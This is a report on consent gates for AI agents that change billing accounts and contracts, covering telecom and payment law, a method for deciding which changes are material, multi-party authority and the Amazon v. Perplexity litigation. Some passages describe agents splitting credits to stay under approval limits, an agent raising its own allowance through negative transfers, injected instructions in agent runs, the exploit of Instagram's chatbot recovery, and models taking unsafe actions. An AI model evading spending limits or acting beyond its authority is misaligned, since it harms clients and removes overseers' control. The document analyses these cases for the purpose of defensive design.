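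The third-party method is the closest to a consent gate. The verifier must have no financial interest in the customer agreeing, and the salesperson must drop off the call once the verifier is connected, so a sales agent, human or AI, can't verify its own sale. The verifier confirms that the person may make the change, wants to make it, and understands that it is a change of carrier and not an upgrade or a consolidated bill. The carrier must record the whole conversation and keep the recording for two years. An automated system may do the verifying, but it must let the customer switch to a live person at any time.

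If a carrier skips these steps, it owes the customer's proper carrier 150% of what the customer paid it, or $90 on a $60 bill. A customer who hasn't yet paid owes nothing for the first 30 days of service after the switch. The carrier that carries out the switch must act promptly and may not verify the request again, so that confirmation doesn't become an obstacle to leaving. A carrier that buys another's customers in bulk can give them 30 days' written notice instead of asking each one.

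A recording of a customer's agreement does not always satisfy the law. FCC staff reviewed complaints from 15 consumers against the carrier USTLD and found violations, even though USTLD produced recordings of third-party verification. The staff noted that a switch between carriers "differs from merely making changes" to a customer's service.

Slamming has since become rare. The FCC released more than 1,500 slamming orders in 2003 and none in 2025 as of July. This is weak evidence that verification worked, because most customers moved over the same period to mobile and internet telephony, which the rules don't cover. Unauthorised switches to those services still produced complaints.

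In July 2025 the FCC proposed to replace the four methods with a single requirement that carriers use procedures "reasonably designed" to verify consent. If a customer disputed a switch, the carrier would still have to prove its case by clear and convincing evidence. eCFR's *Title 47* (2026) still contained the existing rules on 8 July 2026, and no final order appears to have replaced them since.

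### Authenticating a payment in the EU

The EU's second Payment Services Directive and its 2018 technical standards require strong authentication for most payments that a customer starts online. The customer must provide two independent proofs of identity, such as a PIN and a registered phone. For a remote payment, the authentication must also be tied to a specific amount and payee. The customer sees both, and changing either one invalidates the resulting authentication code.

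If a client approves a €52 payment to the broadband company, the approval code works only for that amount and that company. This is very close to approving a fixed change proposal, except that it covers only the payment. It does not show whether the client agreed to pay €52 for 24 months.

Several kinds of payment are exempt, including many payments of up to €30 and repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee after the first. A larger gap is that payments the company starts itself under a mandate from the client, such as direct debits, don't need fresh authentication each time. The company could therefore collect the €200 fee without asking again. For a direct debit in euros, the client generally has eight weeks to get the money back from the bank without giving a reason. But the client would still owe the fee if it was in the contract.

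If a bank does not require strong authentication, the customer generally bears no loss from an unauthorised payment unless the customer acted fraudulently. EU negotiators provisionally agreed on replacement legislation in November 2025, but it includes a transition period, so the current rules should still apply in late 2026.

### The broadband offer under these rules

US broadband companies must also give customers certain information before a sale, under rules the FCC voted to relax in July 2026. The new rules let a telephone salesperson summarise the plan instead of reading out its whole label, but the summary must include the contract terms and any early termination fee (JSI, *FCC Updates Broadband Label Requirements*, 2026). Most of the changes take effect only after the White House's budget office approves them (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FCC Eases Broadband Label Rules*, 2026). An AI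 voice agent selling the 24-month plan presumably has to mention the $200 fee under either version of the rules.

Every row of the table except the last is based on US law. The consequences listed are likely, but they can vary with the facts and with which state's law applies.

| Change | Whose assent is needed | Form it must take | Consequence if absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's agent moves a monthly client to the 24-month plan | Both sides | Acceptance after reasonable notice of the terms, including the fee | The $60 plan continues and the client owes no fee for leaving |
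| Company raises the monthly price under a change clause | The client's, though silence may be enough | Notice, time to review, and a real chance to refuse or leave | The old price continues |
| Client's agent cancels the monthly plan | The client's; the company agreed in the original contract | Whatever notice the contract requires | The plan continues, unless the agent had apparent authority |
| Company's agent waives the $200 fee | Both sides | A promise within the agent's actual or apparent authority, usually with something in return | The client owes the fee, unless they reasonably relied on the waiver |
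| A new carrier takes over the client's traditional landline | The client's and the new carrier's | Authorisation verified by one of the four methods | The new carrier owes 150% of what the client paid it |
| Client in the EU pays €200 online to leave | The client's | Authentication tied to €200 and the company, unless an exemption applies | The client can generally recover an unauthorised payment |

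The rows on plan changes are the least certain when an AI agent is involved. No well-known ruling decides whether an instruction such as "find me cheaper broadband" authorises an assistant to accept a two-year term. *Amazon v. Perplexity* does not settle the question, because it concerned access to computers rather than agreement to terms.

It is also unclear whether telling a client's AI assistant about a change counts as telling the client. Telling a human agent generally does, if the matter falls within the agent's duties. If courts treat software the same way, a company could email a price increase to an assistant that files it as needing no action, and the client's silence might count as acceptance.

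## Deciding which changes are material

A court decides whether a change needed consent after somebody complains, but a company that runs an agent has to decide beforehand, for every change the agent could make. No published method appears to do this for both sides of an account, though research on one-sided approval covers most of what such a method would need.

People should decide in advance which changes are material and not leave this to the agent. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 1,249 partly finished tasks and asked for the next step. When there was no safe way to do what the user wanted, the leading models still took an unsafe step in 27–40% of cases, compared with 5–7% when there was one. In another test, the researchers removed the chance for anyone to review an action before it took effect, and 52.3% of the cases that models had previously handled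 safely became unsafe. Other language models judged the results, and the tasks ranged from smart homes to finance, so the figures are limited evidence about billing agents in particular, but they are still a good reason not to let an agent decide when to ask for agreement.

### The test

The first step is to list every tool that can change an account or contract. One tool often does several jobs. An "update account" tool might correct a street name or replace a bank account, so the list needs an entry for each kind of change. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' tools in this way, giving each tool a class based on the worst thing it can do and a milder class only for narrowly described uses. A tool that nobody has classified gets the strictest class. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's risks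 shift when it gets new tools or credentials, and that the way its capabilities work together can change what it can do. The company therefore has to revisit the list whenever it adds a tool.

The test for each entry is whether the change alters the price, duration, scope of the service, liability, ownership, access to the account, or where payments go.

The next question is who can undo the change, how fast, and at whose cost. Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for restoring the old state exactly. There must be a full record of it, the acting side must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and nobody outside may have seen, received or acted on the new state. If these conditions aren't met, it may still be possible to make up for the change at a known and limited cost, for example with a refund.

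For bilateral consent, the second condition needs adjusting so that it depends on whether the party hurt by the change can undo it. The broadband company can return a client to the old plan in seconds, but the client has to persuade the company to do it.

The undo is also worth testing. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments with files, someone else had done later work in eight cases, and restoring a saved copy erased that work in all eight. Similarly, a company that restores yesterday's copy of an account could delete the payment card the client added this morning.

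Finally, whether a change is material should depend on whom it could make worse off in the worst outcome the tool allows. Shang and colleagues vary six risk factors: how harmful the action is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, how much else depends on the thing being changed, whether anyone can step in first, and whether the action is reversible. A day without broadband is a nuisance for most clients, but it could be dangerous for one whose medical alarm uses the connection.

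The answers lead to four outcomes:

- **Act freely** if the change alters none of the seven things and is easy to undo.
- **Act and notify** if the change only carries out or restores terms that both sides have accepted, if it is an emergency step to protect the client, or if whoever it hurts can undo it quickly and at no cost.
- **Get one side's consent** if the change can make only that side worse off.
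- **Get both sides' consent** if it can make both worse off.

A side that has already agreed to a change through the contract, a published price or a standing consent doesn't need to approve it again. The law may still require both sides to agree to a change that harms only one of them, but the side that benefits has usually asked for the change or will readily accept it.

### Thirteen changes, sorted

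In the table, the broadband company's agent makes each change, and the client has a monthly plan.

| Change | Outcome | Deciding reason |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the client's emails | Act freely | It affects only the client, who can change it back |
| Spelling of the client's name | Act and notify | It is usually harmless, but "Jon" to "Joan" may mean a new account holder |
| Removal of a duplicate charge | Act and notify | It restores the price both sides agreed |
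| Freeze after a suspected account theft | Act and notify | Waiting for consent helps the thief |
| Contact email address | Client's consent | The new address may receive password resets |
| Bank account for refunds or payouts | Client's consent | Money sent to a stranger may not come back |
| Sharing data with a partner company | Client's consent | Nobody can recall data that the partner has received |
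| Upgrade to a faster plan at the list price | Client's consent | The client pays more, and the company has already published the price |
| Cancellation | Client's consent | The client loses the service, and the contract already allows it |
| Waiver of a $200 exit fee | Company's consent | Only the company loses money |
| 12-month commitment at a fixed price | Both sides' consent | The client can't leave freely and the company can't raise the price |
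| Switch to the 24-month plan at $52 | Both sides' consent | The client takes on the exit fee and the company gives up $8 a month |
| Transfer of the account to a flatmate | Both sides' consent, and the flatmate's | The client loses control, the company gets a new debtor, and the flatmate gets the bills |

The first row should be uncontroversial. *WebGuard* (2025), a project on checking web agents' actions, puts language preferences in its lowest risk level, along with logging out and adding an item to a cart.

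For some rows, whether the change is material depends on its direction. Turning data sharing off is easy to reverse, so an agent could do it and notify the client. The spelling row should cover only narrow corrections, such as one that matches the name on the client's payment card, because any other edit to the name could be a change of owner.

Other people might sort some of these changes differently. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools from the two researchers' registry, with an AI proposing most of the ratings. Of the 148 ratings he settled on, 75 matched the registry's draft label, 67 were stricter and 6 were milder. Some of the differences came from unstated assumptions, such as whether an outsider would see the result. Writing down the deciding reason helps people who disagree about an outcome find out why.

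The labels that come with tools are a poor shortcut for deciding which changes are material. Many tools follow the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to software, which lets developers mark a tool as read-only or destructive. When Waghmare and Sufi converted these marks into their own classes, the result differed from their draft label for 118 of 481 tools. Developers also can't use the marks to indicate that a refund or similar step would remedy a tool's action.

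### Small changes that open the way to large ones

Changing the email address on an account can be material, even though it costs nothing and takes seconds to reverse, because anyone who controls the address can often reset the password and then change everything else.

Hackers exploited a closely related weakness in Instagram's AI-assisted account recovery from about 17 April 2026 until early June. According to *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026), they asked Meta's chatbot to use an email address that was not on file for the account. Because of a bug, the system sent the password reset link there without checking the address against the account. This worked on accounts without two-factor authentication and gave the hackers full control of them and any linked accounts. Meta notified at least 20,225 people.

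A change should be treated as strictly as the most harmful action it would let someone take next without another check. This is why changing the contact address requires the client's consent. Domain-name policy similarly treats a change to the owner's email address as material. The consent has to come through a channel the client already controlled before the change, because a thief who supplied the new address could use it to confirm the change.

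A later check can make the outcome less serious. If every password reset also required the client's registered phone, a wrong email address would mostly mean missed bills, and notifying the old address might be enough.

Changes to the approval rules belong in the same group. An agent that can raise its own refund limit from $50 to $5,000 can in effect refund $5,000. Stripe lets a business require approval for creating, editing or deleting an approval rule. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for AI agents, requires a human to authorise any change that gives an agent broader permissions.

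### Better on one term and worse on another

The 24-month plan lowers the price and adds an exit fee. Since the company can't tell whether the client will gain overall, it is better to judge each term separately and classify the whole change by the term that is worst for the client. Waghmare and Sufi do the same with tools that have several effects.

Almost every change is worse in some way. A free router upgrade might use slightly more electricity, and nobody wants to have to approve that. For price and scope, the solution is to require approval only when the loss exceeds a small minimum. This doesn't work for ownership, access or payment destination, because the size of the immediate change is a poor guide to the eventual loss.

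To set the minimum, compare the cost of asking with the harm that asking prevents. Let *p* be the chance that the party would object if it understood the change, *d* the chance that it notices the problem in the request, *h* the harm if the change goes ahead anyway, and *c* the cost of asking, including the delay. Asking is worthwhile when

*p* × *d* × *h* > *c*.

Suppose that 2% of an agent's changes are wrong, that clients notice 70% of these errors when asked to approve a change, and that each request takes 50 cents' worth of a client's time. Asking for approval is then worthwhile when an error would cause more than about $36 of harm. If agents make a tenth as many errors, the threshold rises to about $360.

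But *p* is much higher when the two sides' interests conflict. If half of all clients would turn down the 24-month plan, it is worth asking the client whenever an unwanted change would do more than $1.43 of harm. So a company shouldn't use the same dollar limit for correcting a bill and selling a contract.

### Small changes that add up

Suppose the company may raise the monthly price by up to $5 with notice alone, and its agent adds $2 every quarter. No single rise exceeds the limit, but after three years the client pays $84 a month instead of $60.

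The remedy is to compare each new price with the last one the client actually agreed to. The first two rises, to $62 and $64, need only notice. The third, to $66, needs the client's approval because it is $6 above the agreed $60. If the client approves, $66 becomes the new baseline. Silence shouldn't change the baseline, even where the law treats it as acceptance, because the company could then reset the comparison with every unanswered notice.

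EU rules on public contracts use a similar method. A public body can make small changes to a service contract without a new tender if they come to less than 10% of the initial value and stay under a fixed threshold. Successive changes are judged by their net total. Netting makes sense for a price that goes up $5 and back down again, but less sense across different terms, where a discount could hide a new exit fee.

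Apple's *Handling subscription price changes* describes a weaker rule for subscriptions sold through the App Store. In most countries, a price rise needs the subscriber's consent if it is more than 50% and more than $5 a period, or $50 a year for annual subscriptions. It also needs consent if there was another rise in the past 12 months. Otherwise, notice is enough. Subscribers who don't give a required consent lose the subscription at the end of the billing cycle instead of keeping the old price.

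The 12-month condition covers small price rises made in quick succession, but not large ones spaced further apart. A $60 monthly subscription could go up by exactly 50% every 13 months, to $90, $135 and then $202.50, without requiring the subscriber's consent. Measuring each rise from the last price the subscriber agreed to would prevent this.

According to Apple's *Auto-renewable subscription price increase thresholds*, whether a price rise passes the limit depends on the figures at the time of renewal. A company should apply any limit the same way, because the account may have changed since the agent proposed the new price.

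### Splitting a change to stay under the limit

Credits and refunds are one-off payments with no agreed price to compare them with, so the approval limit needs to apply to a running total. Otherwise, an agent that may give up to $50 without approval can waive a $200 fee by giving four $50 credits. Even without any intent to evade the limit, a model helping an unhappy client might well try $50 after getting an error at $200.

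*RATION* (2026), a system for controlling what agents may do, separates a limit on each action from a limit on the total, which can be a number of calls or an accumulated amount. Stripe's conditions on payment size and request rate don't cap the total directly. If refunds up to $50 need no approval and the sixth request in a day triggers a review, the agent can still refund $250 a day without review.

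A workable rule for one-off payments is to require approval when

payments already made in the period + payments pending + the new payment > the limit.

*AESP* counts pending payments in its rolling daily, weekly and monthly totals. Otherwise, an agent could submit all four credits before the first one goes through.

The total should also be kept for the client's account as a whole, across conversations and agents. Otherwise, an agent that has used up its allowance can ask a second agent to continue. Sikaroudi deals with this by taking the second agent's allowance out of the first one's. An early version of the software accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own allowance by transferring a negative amount to another agent. Sikaroudi has since fixed this, but the same mistake is easy to make in any system that lets credits and charges cancel out.

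Even an accurate total for each client doesn't protect the company from an agent that gives $49 to each of 1,000 clients, so the company also needs a total across all its accounts.

### Three lists in use

Anchor's *What amendments must the client approve?* gives a rule of thumb for a billing product used by service firms. Clients must approve any change that makes them pay more than they agreed. Changes that need approval include an added service, a higher price, a smaller discount, a shorter time to pay, a shorter billing cycle, and a changed description of the service. Clients get an email about every other change.

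This is a good list for catching higher or earlier bills, but it omits other losses. A firm can remove a service and only email the client, even though losing help with taxes could hurt a client much more than paying an extra $10. The list also has no entry for a longer commitment, an exit fee or a cap on liability. The 24-month broadband plan might not need approval because its monthly price is lower. But the entry for service descriptions seems to cover even a corrected typo. Firms can also turn on a setting that makes changes take effect automatically after a set period, so "approval" may only mean that the client didn't respond.

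The grading rules in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* count a cancellation, deletion or modification by the agent as an unauthorised change, and so a violation, only if the customer neither requested nor confirmed it. The rules therefore don't penalise an agent for doing what it was told or for properly refusing a cancellation.

However, the definition accepts either a request or a confirmation. A client who says "find me cheaper broadband" has arguably requested the switch to the 24-month plan without hearing about the fee. The definition also doesn't mention creating something new, such as the extra flight booking that one of Sikaroudi's agents made. It covers only the customer's agreement. The grading rules that protect the company are separate, so a company that copied only this definition into a consent gate would leave itself unprotected. The definition suits its purpose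 of grading finished conversations.

OpenAI's guide for developers whose agents operate a browser or desktop advises letting the user decide whether to buy things, send data, delete or overwrite things, or do anything else that would be hard to undo. Entering private details in a form counts as sending data. The advice would cover the 24-month plan, provided the developer notices that an exit fee makes a contract hard to reverse. But it protects only the agent's user. If a client's assistant persuades the company's agent to waive the fee, the advice doesn't require the company's approval.

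### Lists that are too broad or too narrow

Waghmare and Sufi estimated the effect of different lists by replaying 2,158 recorded agent runs and counting how often each list would have made the agent stop and ask. In some runs, an attacker had planted instructions in the data the agent read. The researchers could identify the harmful action in 29 of the successful attacks.

| When the agent must ask | Requests in 1,209 ordinary runs | Harmful actions stopped, out of 29 |
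|---|---|---|
| Only for high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 |
| For anything that writes | 1,895 | 18 |
| By reversibility class, and more strictly after the agent has read outside data | 1,904 | 29 |

The narrow list produced 43% fewer requests than the list that covered every write, but caught only half as many harmful actions. The third list caught 11 more harmful actions with only nine extra requests, so choosing the right actions can matter more than lengthening the list. All 11 catches depended on treating web pages as a possible route for leaking data, which may not apply to billing. The runs used a single older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the requests went to only one side. A person might have approved some of the harmful actions anyway.

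A list of material changes that is too broad delays harmless changes and gets people used to approving without reading. It can also give one side a veto it shouldn't have, for instance if a client can't cancel until the company agrees. A list that is too narrow lets harmful changes through, and a client who doesn't check the bill may not notice them for months.

Companies are likely to notice unnecessary consent requests much sooner than missing ones, because clients and staff complain about unnecessary requests straight away. A client who was never asked about an exit fee finds out only when they leave. A company that adjusts its list of material changes only in response to complaints will therefore tend to make it too narrow. To correct for this, it could regularly sample changes made without consent and ask the affected clients whether they would have agreed.

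## Finding who must agree and who may speak for them

When a change needs the client's consent, the company has to work out who the client is. A broadband account may be in two names, a parent may have guaranteed the bill, and the person typing in the chat may be an ex-partner who remembers the password. The company also has to work out who can agree on its own behalf, since many employees can edit a plan in the billing system but have no authority to promise a price for two years.

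Researchers on AI agents have written little about who must agree to a change and who may agree on their behalf. For people, ordinary law on accounts and representation covers these questions, though it varies by country and contract. A few design proposals cover them for software.

### Listing the parties

The company can start with the change proposal and ask, for each term, who would pay more, lose a right, take on a duty, or lose control of money or data. It can then check its records for anyone else who has signed something that depends on the account.

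The people in the conversation are a poor guide to who must agree. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) proposes a protocol for agents with different owners. It calls a session "multi-principal" if at least two independent parties each have an agent in it and no party has authority over the others' agents. This definition makes sense for coordinating agents, but it leaves out anyone without an agent. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls such a person a "non-user", meaning someone who doesn't operate the assistant but is affected by its information or actions.

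Guarantors are especially easy to miss. In *Holme v Brunskill*, an English case from 1878, a man had guaranteed that a tenant farmer would return a flock of sheep in good condition. The landlord and the farmer later agreed, without asking the guarantor, that the farmer would give up one field in return for a lower rent. The Court of Appeal released the guarantor because he had the right to decide whether to accept a change unless it was obviously trivial or couldn't harm him.

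A broadband company also protects itself by asking the parent who guaranteed a client's bill before moving the client to the 24-month plan. If it doesn't ask, it could lose some or all of the guarantee, although modern guarantees often include advance consent to changes, and US law may reduce a guarantor's liability only by the loss that the change caused.

### Proof of identity and proof of authority

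A password, a passkey or a code sent to a phone helps prove who someone is, but does almost nothing to prove that this person has the authority to agree to this change for a particular party.

A person can have access to an account without having authority to act for the client, and the reverse is also possible. A business client's IT administrator may log in under their own name, with full access to the telecoms account, but have no power to sign a two-year contract. A court-appointed guardian may have the right to cancel an elderly client's plan without having a login.

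| Person | What they can usually agree to | What shows their authority | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole account holder | Any change to the account | The contract | A court may have given some decisions to a guardian |
| Joint holder | Whatever the account agreement lets one holder do alone | The account agreement | New commitments that bind the other holder |
| Guarantor | Changes to the debt they guaranteed | The guarantee | They can't change the plan themselves |
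| Company officer | Contracts within their role | A board resolution, a signing policy, or a position the company gave them | Spending limits and rules that require a second signature |
| Guardian | Decisions listed in the court order | The order, if it is still in force | Decisions the court kept for itself or left to the client |

Apparent authority may bind a business to its administrator's "yes", but a company that wants the client's real agreement should do more than get a contract that a court would enforce. For a two-year contract, the company could ask the business who may sign and keep the answer on file. It would need to check again from time to time, because officers leave and court orders expire.

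Chen and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of AI assistants that developers had designed around one user but that came to involve other people. They note that the standard chat format puts all human input under a single "user" role, and that an assistant may treat a bystander's speech as the user's own. On a call, a voice agent could hear a client's flatmate say "just take it" and record that as the client's acceptance of the 24-month plan. The review can't show how often this happens, because it included only studies that gave evidence or reasons for such a risk. But the risk is a good reason to collect approval through a step that identifies one person, rather than inferring it from a "yes" in the conversation.

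### When every party must agree and when one is enough

Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, gives a formal rule for combining several parties' authority. SARC is a framework, published in May 2026, for turning legal and business rules into checks that run while an agent works. For each kind of action, the designer must choose one of two rules:

- **All-of:** every relevant principal must have authorised the action, and none may have withdrawn the authorisation. This suits a purchase that needs the requester, a manager and the finance department.
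- **Any-of:** one relevant principal's authorisation is enough. This suits an emergency in which any senior doctor may approve an exception.

"Principal" here covers everyone whose authority matters, including the affected party. The default is all-of, meaning every principal must agree. A designer who wants any-of, where one principal's agreement is enough, must declare it and specify who qualifies.

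If *A*, *B* and *C* are the sets of changes that three parties have authorised, an all-of rule permits the changes in all three sets (*A* ∩ *B* ∩ *C*), and an any-of rule permits the changes in at least one (*A* ∪ *B* ∪ *C*).

Suppose Ana and Ben hold the broadband account jointly and are both liable for the bill. Ana wants the 24-month plan, but Ben is moving out next summer.

| Change | Company | Ana | Ben | All-of | Any-of |
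|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperless bills | Yes | Yes | Yes | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| 24-month plan at $52 | Yes | Yes | No | Blocked | Goes ahead |
| Monthly plan at $40 | No | Yes | Yes | Blocked | Goes ahead |
| Transfer of the account to Ben alone | No | No | Yes | Blocked | Goes ahead |

Under any-of, approval from any one of the three parties is enough, so Ben becomes liable for a $200 fee that he refused. The customers can also give themselves a discount, and Ben can take over the account. The company, as one of the parties, could move Ana and Ben to the new plan when neither wants it.

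A programmer could easily create an any-of rule, where one person's approval is enough, without meaning to. This happens if the software checks whether an authorised person has approved the change and stops at the first match. The mistake would stay hidden on accounts where only one person has to approve, which is probably most of them.

It is better to require agreement from both sides, and to let any one member agree for a side only where that side has chosen to allow it. Many joint bank accounts already have an agreement that lets either holder make payments alone. Ana and Ben could agree that either of them may report a fault or switch to paperless bills, but that both must approve any new commitment.

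English law has a similar default for lasting powers of attorney, which let people choose someone to make decisions for them. If the document names two attorneys and doesn't specify how they should decide, they must act together. The drawback of requiring two attorneys to act together is that if one dies, the other loses their power too, unless the document says otherwise.

Requiring every party to agree also gives each one a veto, including people who are away, estranged or slow to answer messages. If each party answers within a day 90% of the time, independently of the others, the company and one account holder will both answer in time in 81% of cases. Adding a second holder cuts this to 73%. An ex-partner who refuses to sign anything could also keep someone tied to a shared account for years. Protective steps should therefore need only one person's agreement. For example, either holder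 could freeze a joint savings account, but both would have to agree to unfreeze it.

Besanson also requires each rule that the software checks to list the parties whose authority it depends on. If a rule comes from a contract between the company and the client, the software can't settle it with the company's authority alone, because "the contract is bilateral".

Besanson tested the framework on a simulated purchasing task, where it prevented every violation of its strict rules as long as the software could recognise violations perfectly. This supports putting checks before actions, but it doesn't show that companies can list the right parties, which is probably harder.

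If the parties disagree, there may be no one entitled to decide for them. Qian and colleagues note that a dispute between independent parties needs mutual agreement, an arbitration policy settled in advance, or an arbitrator both accept. A new broadband contract is simpler, because the old plan continues if Ben says no.

### Passing authority from one agent to another

A support agent may hand part of its work to a billing agent, which may use yet another agent. Besanson's rule is that authority can shrink along such a chain but never grow. After *k* handovers, the authority left is

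*A*₀ ∩ *A*₁ ∩ … ∩ *A*ₖ,

where *A*₀ is what the original principal may do and each later set is what the next agent may do. Adding another set can remove permitted actions but can't add any.

Suppose a manager may give discounts of up to 20%, lets the support agent give up to 15%, and the billing agent's software can set any price. The limit for the whole chain is 15%. The billing agent may cut the price from $60 to $52 (about 13%) but not to $48 (20%), which the manager would have to approve directly. If no change falls within all of these limits, the work stops.

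Without this rule, an agent could escape any limit by asking a less restricted agent for help, which Besanson calls "constraint laundering". There is also a problem if the billing software checks only the billing agent's own login. The login is valid, so the $48 price goes through even though nobody with authority over that price asked for it. The software therefore needs to receive the limits of the whole chain along with the request.

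The billing agent may not have the facts to apply every limit. If it receives only a price and an account number, it can't tell whether Ben has agreed. Besanson proposes running the check at the last point in the chain where the necessary facts are available. Here the support agent would have to check for Ben's agreement before handing over the work.

### When an agent's "yes" counts

Statutes on electronic agents let software form a contract with no person involved at the time, but they don't give the software authority. An agent's acceptance should count as a party's consent only if someone who could have agreed for that party authorised the agent to accept that kind of change.

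For example, a client might let an assistant accept any plan that costs up to $55 a month, with a commitment of up to 12 months and an exit fee of up to $50. The $52 plan meets the price limit but exceeds the other two, so the assistant can only pass the offer on to the client. It could accept a $54 plan with no commitment or exit fee, because the client's standing consent covers that plan and the assistant only has to check that it fits the limits.

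The prior grant also has to cover the terms that matter. If the $54 plan lets the company sell browsing data, and the client's instructions don't mention data, the assistant should ask the client. Otherwise, the company could set any term the client forgot to limit however it liked.

A broad instruction such as "do whatever you think is best with my broadband" is a harder case. People give human agents this kind of discretion, and a busy client might reasonably prefer an occasional bad plan to spending an evening comparing plans, so forbidding it altogether would be odd. But like "find me cheaper broadband", the instruction doesn't show that the client accepts a $200 fee, so it is worth asking the client again before making a commitment that is expensive to leave.

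An agent can't prove its authority by asserting it, because even apparent authority has to come from the principal's conduct. If an assistant writes "my user has authorised me to accept all terms", the company still needs to check that claim, perhaps against a signed mandate. The same applies when a support agent says it can waive the fee.

### One model serving both sides

The client's assistant and the company's support agent may run on the same model. Sharing a model doesn't by itself invalidate either side's consent, as long as each agent has separate instructions, keeps its side's information private, and acts within the limits its principal set.

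But two agents that run on the same model are more likely to miss the same things, like supervisors who rely on the same misleading summary. If the model tends to overlook exit fees, the company's agent may fail to mention one and the client's agent may accept it without noticing.

The problem is worse if a single agent acts for both sides and sees both sets of instructions. Suppose it knows that the client would pay up to $55 a month and that the company would accept $50. Both grants would cover any price it chose in that range. The $5 difference adds up to $120 over 24 months, and neither side could easily tell whether the agent had favoured the other.

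Human agents generally may not act for both sides of a deal unless both principals know and agree. The same rule makes sense for AI agents. Even with that consent, the shared agent should only draft the terms, and each side's approval should come from a person or from a fixed check against limits the other side can't see.

Qian and colleagues ran their demonstrations with agents that ran on Claude. In one test, three agents reviewed code in 27 seconds with the protocol, compared with 132 seconds when they took turns through a human. But the test measured speed, and fast agreement between copies of the same model is weak evidence that the people they represent would agree.

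### Amazon v. Perplexity

The company is a party to the change, but it also hosts the account, and some companies argue that a client's agent needs their permission even to access it. The main US case on this is *Amazon v. Perplexity*.

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI assistant that can shop for the user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which analyse them and send back instructions for the next step. On the record before the court, only the user's browser communicated with Amazon.

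Amazon told Perplexity before the Comet browser's release that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use its store. Perplexity declined to label the browser's requests so that Amazon could recognise and block Comet's AI assistant. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), she found that Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorised Perplexity's access, whether or not the users had. The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the data they had obtained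 (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). About a week later, two Ninth Circuit judges suspended the order, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

The appeal depended largely on who had entered Amazon's computers. According to Stockopedia, one judge, Eric Tung, suggested that perhaps the user gives Perplexity the key and Perplexity then goes in, and said that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy.

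On 4 August the Ninth Circuit rejected that view and vacated the injunction. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and "whoever" means a person or an organisation. The court held that the assistant is a tool and that the user, whose browser sent the requests, accessed Amazon's computers. Perplexity therefore probably had not, so the court didn't need to decide whether Perplexity had permission.

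Judge Chesney had relied on an earlier Ninth Circuit decision against Power Ventures, a company that caused messages to be sent through Facebook. The appeals court noted that it had mainly addressed authorisation in that case and had assumed access without much analysis. It also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminally liable for using an AI browser. The California claim failed for the same reasons as the federal one. The court added that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

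On 10 September, the court refused Amazon's request to rehear the case, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

The victory is narrow. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", the court wrote. If an assistant runs on its developer's servers and logs in from there, its access might count as the developer's. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the court also left open whether developers could be liable under other laws and whether Perplexity had acted without authorisation.

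Amazon's best remaining option is to rely on its contract with its own customers. In a footnote, the court said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray show how much such terms can matter with an earlier case, in which the data company hiQ won a Ninth Circuit ruling under the CFAA that let it collect public LinkedIn profiles. The lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

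Amazon seems to be taking this route. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The August ruling depended on the record of how Comet worked, so a different record could change the result. The evening before the filing, Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant. Muse users saw a notice that unauthorised agents violate conditions Amazon's customers have accepted. Constantin notes that both moves rely on contract law rather than hacking law.

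### Agents inside bank accounts

The problem is more serious for banks, because a mistaken transfer is harder to reverse than an unwanted purchase. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 22 October that major US banks were finding unauthorised AI agents inside customers' accounts. In most cases, the customer had given the agent a username and password, which most banks prohibit. In others, according to unnamed sources, agents contacted call centres or appeared to take actions the customer hadn't asked for.

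Morgan Stanley has started blocking outside agents, the sources said, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are restricting them. Most banks allow read-only access or are moving towards it, which lets an agent view an account without changing it, as budgeting apps already do.

The evidence that agents went beyond their instructions is thin. Mills gives no count of such cases, and a Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not seen "rogue" agents on its platforms. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) repeats the findings but relies on the same reporting. Many banks also can't tell whether a customer directed what an agent did, so customers may have requested some of the actions that seemed independent.

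A bank that sees a valid login and a $5,000 transfer has some evidence of the customer's identity but very little evidence that the customer authorized the transfer. It can't tell whether the customer asked for the transfer or the customer's agent misread an email, which is worrying in itself.

### Should the host have a veto?

Perplexity argues for user choice on the grounds that people have a right "to have an assistant or an employee acting on your behalf", as CX Dive quotes it. EFF, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity's position in court, argues that the user operates the tool. If a client may compare plans and cancel one, it is hard to see why an agent should not carry out those steps for the client.

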